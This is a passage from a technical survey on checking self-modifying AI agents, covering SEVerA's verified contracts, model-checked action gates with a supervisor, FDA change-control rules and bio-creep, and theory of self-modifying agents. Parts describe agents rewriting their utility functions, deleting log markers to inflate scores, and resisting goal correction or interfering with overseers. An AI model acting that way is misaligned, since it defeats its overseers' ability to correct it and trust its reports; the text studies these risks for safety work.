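All these proofs concern ordinary code. No one can analyze the weights of a large language model in the same way, and further training changes them. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proves properties of the code around each call to a model, so it doesn't need to analyze the weights.

In SEVerA, a language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The program may call other models, but each call needs a contract, which consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The call then works as follows:

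1. The model produces an output.
2. A checker tests the output against the contract. If it passes, the call returns it.
3. If it fails, the model tries again and receives a list of the conditions it failed to meet.
4. After a fixed number of failures (five in the experiments), the call returns the result of a fallback, a program that doesn't use the model and that the verifier has proved to satisfy the contract.

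Whatever the call returns has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the contract. This holds for any weights, even random ones. The verifier can then treat the contracts as facts and prove that the whole program obeys a rule that the user has set. Write Φ for the user's condition on inputs, Ψ for the condition on outputs, and f_θ for the agent when its models have weights θ. Banerjee and colleagues prove that

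for all θ and all x, if Φ(x), then Ψ(x, f_θ(x)).

In one of their examples, a small neural network must return a number between l and u. The fallback takes the network's last answer and moves it to the nearest number in that range. For the payment agent, the invoice reader's contract could require a supplier from an approved list and a positive amount, with "refer this invoice to the clerk" as the fallback. The owner could then train the reader on another 2,000 invoices, as in d_3, without needing a new certificate for this property. The contract doesn't ensure that the amount matches the one printed on the invoice. The owner's only evidence for that is still the 192 correct readings out of 200.

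When SEVerA's planner rewrites the program, the verifier proves the user's rule again from scratch, so the history of the code isn't needed to establish the rule for the current version. The planner also writes the contracts for individual calls, but if a contract is too weak to support the user's rule, the proof fails.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that SEVerA does not verify. The user supplies the basic functions, descriptions of what they do, and some mathematical facts about them, and any of these could be wrong. In the experiments, an automatic translator converted the Dafny program to Python before it ran, so the proof applies to the Python program only if the translation was correct.

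Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on several tasks. In two, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct, but must not change the program itself. In two others, from τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and each tool call must comply with company policy. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed, followed by the share with a violation.

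| Task | Model alone | SEVerA without the rules | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% / 8.1% | 84.8% / 5.1% | 97.0% / 0% |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% / 10.3% | 79.2% / 7.9% | 89.1% / 0% |
| τ²-bench retail | 11.3% / 76.3% | 49.4% / 10.3% | 53.6% / 0% |
| τ²-bench airline | 13.2% / 68.4% | 44.7% / 25.5% | 52.6% / 0% |

The theorem predicts the zeros. The more surprising result is that the rules didn't reduce the success rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the rules help the planner by eliminating bad programs early. The evidence for this is weak on the airline tasks, where only 38 remained for testing after they had set some aside for training and examples, so the gain from 44.7% to 52.6% amounts to three tasks. With the rules, the airline agent never broke company policy, but it still failed nearly half its tasks.

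Another experiment tested the effect of changing the weights. The agent had to turn school mathematics problems into formulas that follow a fixed grammar. Fine-tuning its model raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after.

### Exhaustive checks on a model of the system

A builder can describe the important parts of the system as a small model and check every state the model can reach, instead of proving something about the agent's code. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, does this for a runtime called Antahkarana. A component called the control ring must approve each action before an agent can take it. The control ring issues a single-use token for each action it approves, and the components that act on the outside world accept nothing without a token.

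The model includes only the clock, the verdicts, the tokens, the actions, and a supervisor that can pause or stop the agent. It leaves out the language model. The checker follows every possible step from the starting state until it finds no new states, and it found 291 in total. In all of them, three rules hold: no action happens without a valid token, no action happens in any later tick of the clock once the supervisor has paused or stopped the agent, and no token works twice. This is induction again, since the 291 states include the starting state and no step leads out of them. The paper lists six action-safety rules and often describes all six as machine-checked, but the detailed results for the 291 states cover only these three.

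A faulty checker might approve everything, so the tests also include three versions of the model, each with a deliberate flaw. For each version, the checker must find a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. It found a sequence of 4 steps for the model that lets an action bypass the control ring, 8 for the one that lets the agent escape the supervisor, and 5 for the one that allows a token to be reused. These are the shortest possible sequences, because the checker examines all shorter ones first. The tests show that the checker can detect these three flaws, but not that it would detect others. They would also expose a later edit that made the checker approve everything.

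Antahkarana can also tighten its own policy, but loosening it always requires a person's approval. The agent writes its proposals in a format that can express only policy settings, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so it cannot propose a change to the evaluator. A fixed procedure determines whether a proposal is stricter than the current policy, and a stricter proposal that passes the tests takes effect automatically. The agent must also predict the effect of its proposal on recorded cases, and the system discards the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, the agent lowered the threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59.

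This rule gives a simple invariant. If each policy is at least as strict as the one before, then v_n's policy is at least as strict as v_0's, however many changes came between them. For the payment agent, the rule would allow changes that lower the spending cap but not changes that raise it.

But a stricter setting doesn't always make an agent safer. A learned component produces the risk scores, and if further training lowers them, a threshold of 0.59 could let through actions that the old threshold of 0.80 would have caught before the training. With a lower threshold, the clerk may also get so many notifications that he stops reading them. A spending cap of 0 would stop the payment agent from paying any invoices.

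### From the model to the running code

A proof about a model applies to the running system only if the code behaves like the model. Suppose all payments in the model go through the limiter, so the spending rule holds in every state. If a programmer has left a test script containing the bank password on the payment agent's server, the actual agent could find the script and pay any amount.

To detect such differences, *Falsifiable Release Gates* replays recorded runs of the code through the model. If the model doesn't allow something that the code did, the tests fail. In one test, the model accepted a million artificial traces of permitted behaviour and rejected a handmade trace of an action that bypassed the control ring. Replaying traces can only reveal behaviour that appears in them. According to the preprint, a gap remains between the model and the code, even with monitors that sample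 the live system.

This gap also affects the preprint's main claim, that the safety core held unchanged through six further releases while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Rechecking the same model gives the same result no matter how much the code has changed. The new evidence at each release comes from the tests and the comparison with traces, all of it produced by the author's own test suite, as the preprint acknowledges.

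One of those releases added a gate for changes to the agent's capabilities. The checker went through all 72 input combinations in a model of this gate and confirmed, among other things, that it accepts a change only if the change strictly improves verified correctness. In a run with a real language model, the gate adopted a change that raised accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected one that only made the model more confident. That run is a single measurement on one language model, and the preprint reports it separately from the proved results.

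Necula's method leaves a smaller gap between the proof and the running code, because the computer derives the verification condition from the machine code it will run. His proofs still depend on an accurate description of the processor. SEVerA falls between the two, because it proves properties of the Dafny program but assumes that the translation into Python is correct.

### Properties that resist a formal statement

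All these methods begin with a precise statement of the property. Rules about actions are often easy to state, such as a daily spending limit or a ban on opening a customer's account before checking their identity. Rules about form are also often easy to state, such as requiring that an output follow a grammar or that a file stay unchanged. SEVerA's contracts for model calls must be conditions that a program can evaluate for any input and output.

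Honesty has no agreed formal definition. It might mean that the agent asserts only what is true, or only what it believes, or that it doesn't try to mislead. Checking the first would require a program that compares every assertion with the facts, which would be hard to build even for assertions about invoices. Checking the second would require a way to identify the agent's beliefs, and checking the third would require a way to identify its intentions.

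The payment agent's note from d_2, which asks for short approval requests, shows the difficulty. Suppose Marlow Ltd's bank account changed yesterday, and the agent asks the clerk to approve "80 to Marlow Ltd, routine invoice". The request may be entirely true, but it omits the new account, which the clerk would want to know about.

The owner can require every request to show the supplier, the amount, the account number and the date the account last changed. The harness can add these details itself, and a proof that it always does so would still hold after any edit to the agent's notes. The clerk would then see the new account, but the proof would cover only those four details, so the agent could still describe a suspicious invoice as routine.

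## Which guarantees need a check at every step

Proving something about every change is a lot of work, and some guarantees don't need it. The owner of the payment agent may want to know that the current version obeys the approval rule, that nobody made an unauthorised change, that no payment has ever gone out without the clerk's approval, and that the invoice reader is about as accurate as it was at the start. Each of these needs a check at a different time.

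### Checks that can wait until the end

Suppose the agent has gone through 300 changes and an inspector wants to know whether v_300 calls pay in exactly one place, directly after approve. The inspector can find out by reading v_300, whether or not v_120 did the same and even if the record has gaps. The same is true of any state property that someone can establish from the current version, v_n, with reasonable effort. SEVerA's verifier works this way, since it proves the user's rule afresh for each new program. Inspecting v_n also has an advantage over relying on a chain of certificates, because a false record can't affect the result.

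### Failures that leave no trace

"The owner authorised every change" is a claim about 300 separate events. If one change was unauthorised, the claim is false, and no later change can make it true. The current version may not show this. Suppose d_41 raises the daily spending cap from 100 to 500 without permission, and d_42 restores it to 100. Then v_42 is identical to v_40, and an inspector who sees only v_42 will find nothing wrong.

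The system therefore has to collect evidence at every change, but the evidence can be checked later. If the owner signs each change when approving it, an auditor can verify all 300 signatures at the end of the year. If nobody asked for a signature at d_41, the auditor can't fix that by getting one later, because a late signature would show only that the owner approves of the change at the time of signing.

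"The agent never read the held-out invoices" is harder to establish, because the agent could open the invoice file during ordinary work, between changes, and write what it learned into a note weeks later. A gate that checks the note would not detect that earlier access. Establishing the guarantee requires either a log of every access to the file or a setup that makes access impossible, such as keeping the file on a machine the agent can't reach.

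The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must handle both kinds of history property when it regulates medical software that keeps changing. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to a device and the procedure for making and testing them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan explain how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people developing the model. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test data, the plan should also explain what stops the developers from gradually learning its contents.

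The FDA also treats a listed change as a deviation if the manufacturer doesn't follow the listed procedure, and in most cases the manufacturer will probably need a new application. So two manufacturers could end up with identical software, but only the one that followed its procedure could release it without asking the FDA first.

An auditor who cares only about accuracy can sometimes avoid the question of who has seen the test data. Invoices that arrive after v_n is complete can't have been in its training set, so if v_n reads 192 of 200 of them correctly, the auditor can estimate its accuracy at about 96% without knowing its history.

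### When a late check is too late

Suppose d_7 lets the payment agent set up standing orders at the bank for regular suppliers without asking the clerk, and d_8 removes that code a week later. An inspector who examines v_8 will correctly conclude that it obeys the approval rule, but the bank will still make monthly payments on any standing order the agent set up during that week.

A guarantee about the whole run, such as "no money ever leaves without approval", needs a check before each change takes effect. An auditor could later tell from the bank statements whether the rule held, but finding a violation wouldn't recover the money. The longer the delay between a change and its check, the more a bad version can do. If the operator reviews changes every Friday and the agent makes 30 payments per working day, a bad version could make about 150 payments before it is reviewed.

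The FDA recommends that manufacturers with change control plans test a change before adding it to the device. In the plan, the manufacturer should commit to recording any change that fails its acceptance criteria and leaving that change out of the device. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

An owner can avoid many of these checks by enforcing the rule at each action instead of at each change, as the limiter does for the spending rule. This works only when a program can recognise the forbidden action, so it wouldn't stop the agent from giving the clerk a misleading summary.

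### When many small checks are cheaper

Some state properties take a long time to establish from scratch. Suppose a full review of the payment agent's harness takes 40 hours, and confirming that a typical edit creates no new route to the bank takes 15 minutes. If an operator wants assurance after each of 20 changes, 20 full reviews would take 800 hours. One full review of v_0 and 20 short checks would take 45 hours and, by the inductive argument, give the same assurance.

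If someone has already reviewed v_0, an auditor who cares only about v_20 can check the changes since then in 5 hours instead of reviewing the whole harness again. At 160 changes, both methods take the same time, and beyond that a full review is faster.

For properties like this, checking every change saves work but isn't necessary. If nobody checked d_12, the operator can review v_12 in full and continue from there. For a history property, reviewing v_12 can't make up for the missed check.

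The short checks also have to catch edits that are harmless individually but harmful together, like the higher spending cap and the extra invoices. The FDA recommends that manufacturers test planned changes individually and together, and describe how each change affects the others. In return, when a manufacturer later applies for a change outside the plan, the FDA doesn't intend to review the changes made under the plan again, though it still needs to understand how the current device performs.

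### Why "about as good as the last version" does not chain

An operator may be willing to accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a faster or cheaper invoice reader. Let a_k be the accuracy of v_k in percent, and suppose the gate accepts a change if it costs at most e points:

a_k ≥ a_(k−1) − e.

Applying this n times gives

a_n ≥ a_0 − n × e.

No stronger guarantee follows, because each approved change may lower the reader's accuracy by the full e points. If the reader starts at 96% and e is 1, its accuracy may be 95% after one approval, 94% after two, and 76% after 20. At 76%, it makes six times as many mistakes as it did at the start, even though the gate applied its rule correctly every time.

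The usual inductive argument doesn't help, because an invariant must describe a single version, and "at most one point worse than the previous version" compares two. If no drop is allowed (e = 0), each version is at least as good as its predecessor, and therefore at least as good as all its ancestors. Small disagreements between versions can add up just as small losses of accuracy can. If each version disagrees with the one before on at most 1% of invoices, v_20 could disagree with v_0 on 20% of them.

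The simplest remedy is to compare every version with v_0:

a_k ≥ a_0 − e.

The gate then accepts the change that brings the invoice reader's accuracy to 95% and rejects the next one, which would lower it to 94%. Accuracy stays at 95% or above whether there are 20 changes or 2,000. "At least 95% accurate" is also a property of a single version, so anyone can check it for v_n without looking at the versions in between. The operator does have to keep v_0 in working order, because if suppliers have since changed their invoice format, its old score may mean little and both versions have to be tested on the same new invoices.

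Another remedy is to halve the margin with each change, starting at half a point. The total loss then never exceeds one point. But the margin for the tenth change is about a thousandth of a point, which is far too small to measure with any realistic number of invoices.

If the gate compares each candidate only with v_0, the reader may improve to 99% and a later change may bring it back down to 95% and still pass. To prevent this, the gate can compare each candidate with every version it has accepted so far, so that the reader can never fall more than one point below its best. In practice the gate has only measured scores, and the highest of many measured scores is usually partly due to luck, so this rule may reject some harmless changes.

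### Bio-creep in medical software

The same drift can happen in drug trials, where statisticians call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, the standard can slip a little with every approval. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) used simulations to test whether this would also happen to diagnostic software that manufacturers update frequently.

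In the simulations, a manufacturer keeps proposing new versions of a program that detects a disease, and an automatic policy approves or rejects them. The policy compares versions on sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A candidate is acceptable relative to an older version if at least one measure is higher and neither is more than five points lower, so a change that only makes the program worse is never acceptable, however small the loss.

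Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the first version forever.
- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the version approved most recently.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the first version.
- **BAC** tests each candidate against every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version.
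- **BABR** makes the same comparisons, but it can take more risks after it has found clear improvements.

They ran each policy 50 times in several scenarios. In "gradual decline", each candidate is 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swap roles each time. Two such changes therefore make the program worse on both. In "rise and fall", the candidates improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In "more data", the manufacturer retrains the same model on a growing dataset. In "large gains", each candidate is four points better than the approved version on both measures.

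The table gives the average sensitivity in percent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Gradual decline, final version | Rise and fall, final version | More data, average over the run | Large gains, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
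| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

The first column shows bio-creep. Reset approved about nine changes and lost seven points of sensitivity and almost as much specificity, even though its rule required every change to improve one measure. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved only about one change and lost about a point.

Baseline did badly in "rise and fall". The first version was weak and almost any candidate could beat it, so Baseline approved about 42 changes, many of which produced a worse version than the one in use. Its final version was still five points better than the first, but five points worse than the final versions from Reset, BAC and BABR.

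The last two columns show that the error-controlled policies, BAC and BABR, miss more improvements than Reset and Blind. With more data, their sensitivity averaged 1.5 points lower than Reset's and almost ten points lower than Blind's. With large gains, it averaged about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Reset's and about 3.5 lower than Blind's. Blind does best in these scenarios because nearly every candidate is an improvement, which a real regulator can't know in advance.

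By the end of both scenarios, all the policies except Fixed had reached almost the same accuracy, about 95% in the more-data scenario and 80% in the large-gains scenario. So the drawback was mostly delay, with patients getting an inferior version for longer. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4% in the large-gains scenario, but the accuracy in their table is 80.2% for both.

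These policies also have limits for a long-lived agent. BAC's cap of 0.2 applies to each window of 15 steps, so over 150 steps it allows about two bad approvals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that controlling errors indefinitely would mean giving up many improvements, and suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years.

The guarantee also assumes that if one version is better than another now, it will stay better. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, BAC ended with a version that had 63% sensitivity, while the first version would have had 77%. The payment agent could have the same problem if, for instance, one version of the reader is better on December invoices and another is better on the rest.

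### How regulators choose the reference

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 FDA discussion paper that proposed change control plans without specifying how to test the changes. The 2024 guidance is more specific and recommends testing each newly modified device against both the original device and the last modified version. The manufacturer should also assess the effect of each planned change relative to the unmodified device, and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes. In the current version, reissued under the same title in August 2025, the FDA still asks for a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

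One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms, but its sensitivity has to stay within a set margin of the original device's. If each version were compared only with the previous one, sensitivity could fall by as much as 20 times the margin over 20 rounds of retraining.

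Even if a gate compares each new version with both the original and the last version, performance can still decline over several steps. Suppose the invoice reader has improved from 96% to 99%, and the gate allows a loss of one point from either version. The reader can then fall from 99% to 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%, passing both tests at each step. BAC's rule of comparing with every approved version would stop the decline at 98%.

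American law fixes the reference in another way. A manufacturer can bring a new device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, if a device has changed under a plan, only the version from before those changes can serve as the predicate.

The reference can still move, because the modified version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later application. A long series of such clearances could in principle drift too, but the FDA would have reviewed every step.

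In China, a manufacturer that retrains a model compares the new version with the last registered one, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If the performance differs by a statistically significant amount, the change counts as major and needs a new submission. Otherwise the manufacturer can manage the change itself. The reference version stays the same through a series of minor changes, which limits drift. But a small test can easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the new version is as good.

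The FDA's approach relies on knowing the changes in advance. It recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In another version of the intensive care example, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't mention this ability, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before advertising it.

A self-modifying agent may propose changes that nobody anticipated, so its owner could at most specify which kinds are allowed. The FDA suggests setting boundaries on the range of updates that software applies automatically. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that the agency published in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI, which can change through their underlying model, prompts or guardrails. A self-modifying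 agent can edit much the same parts, but the discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to any approach.

### Where each check must fall

For the payment agent, the timing of the checks and the consequences of missing one are as follows.

| Guarantee | Example | When to check | If someone misses a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State property that is easy to check directly | v_n calls pay only after a yes from approve | Once, on v_n | Inspect v_n now |
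| History property | The owner authorised every change | Collect evidence at every change, or continuously for claims such as "never read the test data"; judge it at any time | Nobody may ever be able to establish the property |
| Guarantee about the whole run | No money ever leaves without approval | Before each change takes effect, or before each payment | A bad version may already have sent money |
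| State property that is costly to check afresh | No route to the bank bypasses the limiter | Once in full on v_0, then briefly at each change | Review a later version in full and continue from there |
| Relative guarantee | The reader is at most one point less accurate than v_0 | Compare v_n with v_0, or every version with v_0 if none may fall below the limit | Compare the current version with v_0, not with its predecessor |

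## Certifying the agent that makes the changes

If the agent never chose a harmful change, an auditor could skip checking individual changes and examine only how v_0 makes its choices. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) works out when this is possible for an idealised agent that always picks the best option by its own standards.

### Three ways to judge a change

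In their model, the agent picks an action at each step and then receives an observation from the world. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action based on all previous actions and observations. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. If the agent picks its current policy, it does not modify itself.

A utility function u gives each step a score from 0 to 1, based on the history so far. The agent multiplies each future score by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay, then adds up the results. With γ = 0.9, a perfect score at every step gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the maximum total is 1/(1 − γ).

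The agent can also replace its utility function, and its later policies pursue the new one. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the first utility function, u_1, which they assume captures what the designers want. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, and that no utility function rewards or punishes modification itself.

Let h be the history up to step t, a the next action, and h′ the history after that action and the observation that follows it. The action a sets the next utility function u_(t+1) and the next policy π_(t+1). Write V^π(h′) for the value of following π from then on, and E for the average over the observations the agent expects. The agent could value an action in three ways:

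- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_(t+1)(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γ V^(π_(t+1))(h′)]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but recognizes that the new policy will choose its actions.

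Suppose the payment agent scores 0.9 on an average day and could rewrite its scoring function so that every day scores 1. It would then have no reason to pay invoices correctly, so suppose also that its average by the old score would fall to 0.2 from the next day on.

| Agent | Value of keeping the scoring function | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
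| Realistic | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function because it scores each candidate function by the utility that function itself would assign, so the one that is easiest to satisfy scores highest. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing a utility function that is constantly 1 is optimal for such an agent, since it earns the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This remains true if the agent correctly anticipates how its policy will change. Their example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets the program set its own utility to 1. After that, its utility can fall only if someone changes the setting back.

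The ignorant agent is indifferent. Any successor has the same value in its calculation, so it may install a harmful one by accident.

### When self-modification is harmless

The main theorem concerns an agent whose first policy, π_1, is optimal by the realistic formula with u_1. For every step t and every sequence of observations,

Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h)),

where h is the history that the agent's own choices have produced and Q_1 is the realistic value by u_1. Whatever policy the agent has adopted by step t, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one π_1 would have chosen.

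The proof is by induction. Suppose π_t acts optimally by u_1 but is about to install a successor that acts suboptimally after some observation. It could take the same action in the world and install π_1 instead. π_1 would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing π_1 has the higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that π_t acts optimally. The invariant is "acts optimally by u_1", and each version acts as a gate when it picks its successor.

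Hibbard had obtained a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily. It doesn't cover situations that the agent's own choices rule out. A later policy may act badly in those situations, so an auditor who tests v_n in an artificial situation could see behaviour that would never occur in use.

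Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The theorem above proves the "if". The "only if" rests on the results for hedonistic and ignorant agents, for which some optimal policies perform arbitrarily badly. An ignorant agent may still avoid harm by luck, so "only if" means that its safety is not guaranteed. The model excludes other designs, such as agents whose utility function penalises modification.

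"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by u_1 and the agent's own beliefs. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the board display to report a win, because that changes the evidence without changing the utility function. In the DGM experiment where an agent deleted the log markers, a realistic agent that valued the reported score would have approved of the edit.

If u_1 contains a mistake, a realistic agent has reason to protect the mistake. Suppose the payment agent's score ignores late fees, and the owner wants to correct this. A corrected successor would do slightly worse by the current score, so the agent has reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that such an agent also has reason to interfere with the people who set and enforce its goal, if they obstruct it.

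*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a remedy in which the designers let the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that it gains nothing by spending resources to prevent one. They then give it the new goal of taking the actions that would be good under the old goal if it accepted updates. This removes the incentive to resist, unless the old goal included the agent's own survival as an end in itself. An auditor would then have to establish that the agent has the new goal.

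### Agents that are almost rational

No real agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents with four kinds of imperfection. The table gives the most value that each kind of agent can lose, out of the value still attainable at step t.

| Imperfection | Definition | Largest loss at step t | Grows with time? |
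|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | At the start, the agent's plan is worth at most ε less than the best plan | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong utility function | Every score is within ε of the correct one | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Wrong beliefs | Every probability for the next observation is within ε of the correct one | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| Impatience | The discount factor γ is below the correct one, γ* | Depends on γ and γ* | No |

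The exponential bound follows from discounting. Suppose the policy in use at step t loses δ of the value attainable from then on. Discounted to step 1, that loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. The first policy was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the maximum attainable value.

Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, or 1% of the maximum of 10. The bound is 0.1 on day 1, about 0.3 on day 11, 1 on day 23, and the full 10 from day 45. An agent can lose the full 10 if, for example, it pays invoices perfectly for 44 days and then installs a successor that pays none. Discounted to day 1, that loss is only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. This takes only one change, so the bound grows with time rather than with the number of changes. With γ = 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the bound would take about 460 days to reach a total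 loss.

The bound is also an average over possible outcomes, so an unlikely event can bring a large loss much sooner. If the agent assigns a 1% probability to the bank changing its login page today, it could install a successor that stops paying whenever that happens. The agent would lose 9 of the 10 points in that case, but only 0.09 on average.

The loss from the other imperfections doesn't grow, because the agent still optimises perfectly, only by a slightly wrong standard, and every successor it installs does the same. The loss can still be large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, seven perfect days are worth about 5.2, and all the days after them together about 4.8, so the agent would choose seven perfect days followed by nothing over seven bad days followed by perfection. If the correct factor is 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

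These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent will do this badly. Their contrast with agents that can't modify themselves also depends on assuming that the unchanging agent is within ε of the best in every situation, while assuming this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. A program that never changes could also contain an instruction to stop paying on day 45 and still pass the same test on day 1.

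There is still a reason to treat the two differently, which is that someone can examine an unchanging program once, including any such instruction, whereas v_0's successors may not exist yet. If every version stayed within ε of the best for as long as it ran, the loss would never exceed ε. But confirming that requires examining each new version, and certifying the agent was supposed to make that unnecessary.

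### The versions an agent could reach

A real agent also has to learn from limited data which changes are improvements. If it tries enough changes on the same 200 test invoices, one change may score well by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition under which learning from limited data still comes with a guarantee.

A learner that sorts invoices into genuine and forged chooses from a set of sorting rules, called its hypothesis class H. The VC dimension of H is the largest number of invoices that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "forged if the amount is above c", for all values of c, have VC dimension 1. They can label any one invoice either way, but no rule labels the smaller of two invoices forged and the larger genuine.

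A class of rules is distribution-free PAC learnable if some learning procedure works for every source of data. For any positive ε and δ, there must be a number of examples, the same for every source, after which the procedure's error rate is within ε of the error rate of the best rule in the class with probability at least 1 − δ.

A self-modifying agent can change H itself. Wang and colleagues therefore take every class that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes, and combine them all into one large class G. Assuming that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, they prove that

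G is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if there is a finite K such that VC(G) ≤ K.

The proof applies the classical theorem for fixed classes to G. The new part is the choice of G, which includes versions that the agent never adopts.

Limiting the size of each change doesn't bound G, because the agent can keep making small changes forever. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever that increases its utility. Each step adds only 1 to the VC dimension, but without a cap on the degree, the VC dimension can grow without limit.

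Even limiting the VC dimension of every version isn't enough. Suppose the payment agent's fraud check is a fixed list of forged invoices, and the agent may replace the list with any other. Each version contains a single rule, so its class has VC dimension 0. But for any labelling of any set of invoices, some list produces exactly those labels, so G has infinite VC dimension. The agent can always find a list that is right about all 200 test invoices, and that list may be useless for the next one.

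On a real computer, K is always finite. An agent whose modifiable state fits in one megabyte, or 8 million bits, has at most 2^8,000,000 possible versions, and a set of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. So K is at most 8 million if each version contains one rule. That satisfies the theorem, but in practice a guarantee is useful only if the number of examples is much larger than K, which at this bound means far more than 8 million examples.

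Wang and colleagues turn the condition into a gate. Before anyone looks at the test data, the designers fix a family of rules with VC dimension at most K. The gate accepts a change only if the new class lies inside this family and the new version's test error is at least 2ε_V + τ lower than the old version's. Here ε_V is a bound on the gap between test error and true error that, with high probability, holds for every rule in the family at once. When the bound holds, the test errors of the old and new versions are each off by at most ε_V, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, however many changes there are.

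This test is hard to pass. Up to a constant factor, ε_V is the square root of (K + ln(1/δ_V))/n, where n is the number of test examples and δ_V is the chance that the bound fails. If that factor is 1, K is 10 and δ_V is 5%, then 200 test invoices give an ε_V of about 0.25, and the gate would accept only improvements of more than 50 percentage points. It would need about 21,000 invoices to accept an improvement of five points, like the one from d_3.

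Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often learn far better than such worst-case bounds suggest. An agent whose capacity outgrows every bound therefore loses a guarantee but may still perform well. The position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the condition to safety training and argues that a finite set of corrections may no longer generalise once an agent's capacity grows without limit. That could happen, but a worst-case theorem is not evidence that it is likely.

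### What past changes reveal about an agent's goals

Suppose the payment agent's record contains 300 harmless changes. A realistic agent could have produced this record, but so could an ignorant agent that happened to pick harmless successors, or a hedonistic agent that hasn't yet found a way to edit its scoring function. A single change that made the score easier to earn would be strong evidence against the agent, but the absence of such a change proves little.

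Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

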